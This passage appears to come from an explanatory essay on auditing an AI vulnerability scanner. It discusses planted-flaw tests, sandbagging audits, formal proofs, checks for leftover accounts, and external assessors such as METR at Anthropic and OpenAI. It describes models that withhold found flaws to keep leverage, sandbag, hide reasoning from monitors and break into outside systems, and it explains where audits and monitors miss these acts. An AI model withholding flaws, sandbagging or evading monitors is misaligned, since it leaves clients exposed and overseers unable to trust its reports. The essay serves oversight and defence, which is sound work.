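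Keeping the transcript for a fixed number of days is probably the wrong rule, because a description of a flaw is most dangerous before the repair, while evidence about the model's conduct may matter long afterwards. The company could tightly restrict access to the transcript until it has fixed the flaws and installed the repairs, then keep it for several more years, when a thief would gain much less from reading it.

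## Auditing what was found, changed and kept

If the water company keeps full records of a job, it can check afterwards whether the model reported every flaw it found, whether the repairs are sound, and whether the model kept anything. Repairs are the easiest to check because an auditor can examine the code. Withheld flaws and hidden copies are harder to check for, because an auditor who finds none can't be sure there were none.

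### Was everything reported?

One test is to plant flaws in a copy of the code and count how many the model reports. The best-known trial with planted flaws is the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. According to *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the competition, the teams' systems had to find and repair flaws in real C and Java programs without human help. DARPA says the organizers put 70 new flaws into 54 million lines of code for the final.

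The finalists found 54 of the 70 planted flaws (77%) and repaired 43 (61%), according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The 77% includes every planted flaw that at least one team found, so no single system found a larger share, and most systems probably found fewer.

In the early 1970s the computer scientist Harlan Mills suggested using planted errors to estimate how many real ones remain. If the systems found real flaws at the same rate as planted ones (54 of 70), their 18 real finds would imply about 23 real flaws in total, leaving only five unfound in 54 million lines of code. That is implausibly few, given how many flaws Anthropic's models have since found in open-source software. Probably either the real flaws were harder to find than the planted ones, or the competition steered the systems towards the code that contained the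 planted ones.

A good score is even weaker evidence of honesty. The client already knows about every planted flaw, and a dishonest model might report what it expects its client to know and withhold the rest. Finke and colleagues trained a model that did this.

A model that couldn't tell planted flaws from real ones might pass too. Suppose it finds all 70 planted flaws but has a 1% chance of withholding each flaw it finds. The chance that it reports all 70 is 0.99^70, or about 49%. If it leaves one out, the client will probably assume the model failed to find it. Withholding a single real flaw may be enough to give the model latent leverage.

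Testing with planted flaws catches a model that often withholds what it finds, and it also shows a client whether a scanner is any good. The client should run the test on a separate copy of the software so that no planted flaw is left in the original by mistake.

### Repeat scans

A second scan can show roughly how much the first one left out. The method comes from biology, where researchers estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and counting the marked fish in a second catch.

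Suppose one scanner finds 40 flaws and another finds 30, with 20 of them found by both. The second scanner found half of the first one's flaws. If it also found half of all flaws, there are about 60 in total. Together the two scanners found 50, so about ten would remain undetected.

The calculation assumes that the scanners miss flaws independently, but two copies of one model tend to miss the same ones. If the second scanner is a copy of the first, it might also find 40 flaws, 38 of them the same. The estimated total is then 40 × 40/38, or about 42, which is also the number of different flaws the two copies found. The client would conclude that none were left, although 18 of the 60 flaws had not been found. The estimate could also miss flaws that the model withheld on purpose, since both copies might withhold the same ones.

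A human expert or another developer's model would therefore help more, as would an older kind of tool that feeds a program random inputs until it crashes. A newer model also helps, because a client who rescans old code with a better tool is also checking the earlier scanners' work. By then, though, a withheld flaw may have gone unfixed for years.

### Testing for withheld ability

Auditors could also study the model directly for signs that it is sandbagging, or performing below its ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tests how well this works. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests. A second team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

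The second team first had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine the models' internal signals. It then had another 80 hours, in which it could also train them. The table gives its final estimates of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | Estimate without training | Estimate with training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
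| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the team classified only one model correctly. It wrongly flagged all three honest models and concluded that only Cedar, a sandbagger, was fit for use. In the second phase, it got two right. Guessing would have got two or three right on average. Taylor and colleagues say the team probably overstated its confidence, but that wouldn't change which models it suspected in the first phase.

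Some of the false alarms came from odd but harmless habits that the first team had given its models. Real models have odd habits too, so an auditor could easily flag an honest vulnerability scanner by mistake.

Training worked much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. After training on a single correct example of a task, both sandbagging models performed that task to their full ability. But some honest models also improved, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Oak underperformed only on security challenges, and the team ran out of time before it could train Oak on one. A later analysis suggested that this training would have exposed Oak.

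A company that mainly wants its flaws repaired can tolerate this ambiguity. If training makes a scanner report ten more flaws, the company can fix them without knowing whether the scanner had hidden them or had only become better at finding flaws.

The example has to come from the task itself, because training on other tasks did not remove the sandbagging. For a vulnerability scanner, that probably means using known flaws in similar code. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models trained to underperform may be easier to correct than models that started underperforming on their own. Their tests had clear right answers, unlike a search for flaws in real software.

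Ryd and colleagues address imperfect supervision in *Removing sandbagging in LLMs by training with weak supervision* (2026). Security reviewers often face this problem because a model may understand the code better than they do. Even if weak supervision can improve a model's work during training, an auditor would still have to check that the model works as hard afterwards, when nobody is correcting it.

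### Was the repair sound?

A maintainer can check a repair by repeating the steps in the bug report, to see whether the flaw remains, and by running the program's usual tests, to see whether anything else broke. Neither check is likely to reveal a weakness that the repair added. Someone has to read the changes to find one, which is much easier if the model has changed six lines than if it has rewritten the file. A client can therefore insist on small repairs and reject any change unrelated to the reported flaw.

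Formal verification can give a stronger guarantee. Someone writes a precise statement of what the program will or won't do, then writes a mathematical proof of that statement. Another program, called a proof checker, checks each step of the proof. A proof can cover every possible input, while tests cover only the inputs that someone tries. A program that reads eight bytes has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion every second would need more than 580 years to test them all.

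The client doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, because a checker rejects any invalid proof, and the checker is a small program that people can verify separately. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes writing proofs a good task for language models, since a model whose proof is rejected has to try again.

Proofs used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and a partner, Theorem, announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs that made the property false.

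One result in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) concerns a library for RISC-V computer chips. Claude proved that certain test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof doesn't cover longer inputs, programs that run several tasks at once, or other kinds of error.

Memory errors cause many serious vulnerabilities, so proving that code has none is valuable. But such a proof would still succeed if the water company's pump software accepted an empty password, because that flaw doesn't require a memory error. Someone at the company therefore has to read the statement the model proved and decide whether it covers what matters. If the model that repaired the code also chose the statement, the company needs to check that choice as carefully as it would have checked the code.

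The evidence from older verified software is encouraging. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah reported finding more than 325 bugs in C compilers, the programs that turn C code into something a computer can run. The exception was CompCert, much of which its developers had proved correct. After about six processor-years of testing, its latest version had produced no wrong programs, and the bugs in an earlier version were in parts without proofs.

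A proof about source code also doesn't establish that the company is running that code. To check this, two parties who don't share equipment can each build the program from the approved source and compare the results bit by bit. If the results differ, something other than the source has affected at least one of them. This works only if the developers have made the build process exactly repeatable, and many still haven't.

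### Was anything kept?

An auditor can list the places where something could remain after the session ends and check each one. The company can also often remove the risk without finding out whether the model kept anything.

| Place | What an auditor can check | What helps even without evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notes and saved conversations | Files that are new since the job began | Deleting the model's workspace |
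| Accounts and keys | Accounts that are new since the job began | Replacing every key the model could have read |
| Code and settings | Differences from the approved changes | Rebuilding from approved copies |
| The provider's records | How long the provider keeps them and who can read them | Repairing the flaws they describe |
| A later model's weights | Whether that model knows details it shouldn't | Repairing the flaws |

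The account check needs an inventory made before the job. If the company lists its administrators only afterwards, it may not recognize that one is extra. The inventory also has to include the keys that programs use to log in to one another, which usually outnumber people's accounts. As OpenAI found in July, deleting the accounts isn't enough if the material for making new ones is still there.

A client can check whether a developer has trained a model on the client's files by adding an invented detail to them, such as a pump that doesn't exist, and later testing whether a new model has learned it. In *The Secret Sharer* (2019), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues developed a precise version of this test. They added made-up secrets to a model's training data, then compared the probability the model gave each one with the probabilities it gave other possible secrets of the same form. If the inserted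 secret ranks first among a million, the result is very unlikely to be chance. A negative result is less informative, because the model may have learned other parts of the files, or its answers may not reveal what it learned.

Activity logs can show what the model wrote, opened and sent, if the search covers all of them. Anthropic's first search for tests in which Claude had reached the real internet found only three of the four cases in which it had broken into outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth case, from January. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering material for METR.

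Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The episode suggests that outside assessors help even before their assessment begins, since preparing the records for METR exposed the gap.

Logs are no use for auditing agents that nobody monitors. Anthropic's August risk report distinguishes monitoring that examines a model's work afterwards from measures that block an action before it happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending the after-the-fact monitoring to "most other forms of internal frontier agentic usage", so some of the company's agents must have worked without it before, and a few may still do so. Anthropic is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards, which would be a common way for agents to go unlogged.

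The monitoring system can also have flaws. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems for agents, with the company's permission, and found several new vulnerabilities. An auditor who relies on logs therefore also needs some evidence that the agents couldn't alter them.

### Weapons inspectors in Iraq

Auditors can also go wrong by treating gaps in the records as proof that someone kept something. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors had to establish whether Iraq had kept any chemical, biological or nuclear weapons programs. Iraq denied for four years ever having an offensive biological program. It admitted to one only in July 1995, after the inspectors confronted it with evidence such as unexplained imports of bacterial growth medium. The next month Hussein Kamel, who had overseen the weapons programs, defected to Jordan.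 Iraq then handed over a huge collection of documents, which it said it had found on his chicken farm, and admitted that it had put biological agents into weapons.

By then, however, Iraq no longer had most of the weapons. It had secretly destroyed many of them in 1991, without inspectors present or proper records, so it could not account for them later. The United States and its allies took the gaps in its records, among other evidence, as signs of hidden stocks, and invaded in 2003. The teams that searched the country afterwards found no stockpiles.

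A company that wipes a model's workspace without keeping a sealed copy is in a similar position. If a flaw turns up later, an honest model could come under suspicion, and the company might withdraw a useful tool or redo months of work unnecessarily.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Clients can check their own accounts and code, but they depend on the developer to tell them how a model was trained and how it behaves elsewhere. Outside assessors can examine some of that on the public's behalf.

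An early example is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage that could contribute to a later catastrophe. METR read the full report, an internal review and other unpublished material, and questioned staff. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions the argument depended on, but it couldn't publish the answers.

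METR agreed with the overall conclusion and with the assessment of code backdoors, one of the report's nine pathways. It was less convinced that Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning. METR thought the model might not need to write down simple misaligned reasoning, so monitors that read its reasoning could miss it. METR also disagreed with Anthropic's claim that a misaligned model would rarely benefit from performing below its ability. It pointed out that a model might do so to hide its abilities while it waited for a better opportunity. That disagreement matters more than the overall rating when assessing a scanner that withholds flaws.

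Anthropic let METR read everything it had removed from the public version of its report and asked whether the removals were appropriate, and METR thought they were (Anthropic, 2025). Readers still had to rely on METR's judgment, but that is better than relying only on the company's.

Later reviews have been more critical. METR (2026) found in May that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic prepared changes. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic uses as an early warning.

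### Employee-like access

*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that assessors need to work inside AI companies. According to the paper, a test of the finished model just before release could not have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every agent.

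In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff, including company equipment and internal tools. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their own conclusions. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive information (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, cautions in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

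Redaction has already limited what the public learns. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the assessors could state their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep other AI developers from benefiting. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

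Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that look worse, since Anthropic could have blocked publication altogether. Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers had seen only its internal report, so it had much less to protect. Assessors with deeper access will probably have to leave out more of what they see, and readers will have to rely more on the assessors' judgment.

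### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own program on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each of the four organizations has a separate subject.

| Assessor | Subject | Important limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent evidence, to publish what employees say |
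| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that its monitors missed | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Can't publish results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publicly explain how such removals affect its conclusions.

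Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of the assessment in unusual detail. Transluce staff get six weeks of access to a handful of models, selected tests and a large number of transcripts. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment, and the full findings go to a safety committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

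The rule about internal models is a serious restriction because OpenAI's most capable models usually run inside the company first, and a model that left access behind for others might do it there. Transluce could tell the committee, but the public wouldn't learn about it from the assessors' report.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access. Safety researchers told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the program falls far short of this, and Transluce itself writes that its access isn't comparable. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026) thinks the four organizations are good choices and the investigations valuable, but agrees that the program doesn't meet the promise.

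METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also assessed the risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in particular whether agents might start running outside the company's control. This question is close to the problem of leftover access, but the report covers only the AI companies. None of these assessors is responsible for checking what a model left at a bank or a waterworks.

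### Reporting and audit laws

California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to report serious safety incidents since January 2026. They have 15 days after discovering an incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and fines for a first violation can reach $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

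These deadlines would apply to latent leverage only if it counted as an incident. California's definition includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Hiding a collection of serious vulnerabilities from the developer might qualify. Misleading only the client probably wouldn't, because the definition refers to deceiving the developer. A forgotten administrator account wouldn't qualify either unless it led to serious harm.

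The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be extortion if a person did it, but only if the risk is of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A threat against one small utility would usually fall below that threshold.

The deadlines also start only when someone notices an incident, so they do nothing to bring a withheld flaw to light.

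Regular audits could help, because they don't depend on someone noticing an incident first. Illinois passed the first state law to require them. From 2028, large frontier developers will need an independent audit every year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If a developer's safety commitments cover monitoring or credentials, an auditor might check whether it monitors all its agents or cancels their credentials on time. The duty falls on the developer, however, so the audit wouldn't normally extend to a client's network. A water company that wants an independent check for leftover accounts and notes will have to arrange one itself, preferably before the job starts, while it can still make a clean inventory.
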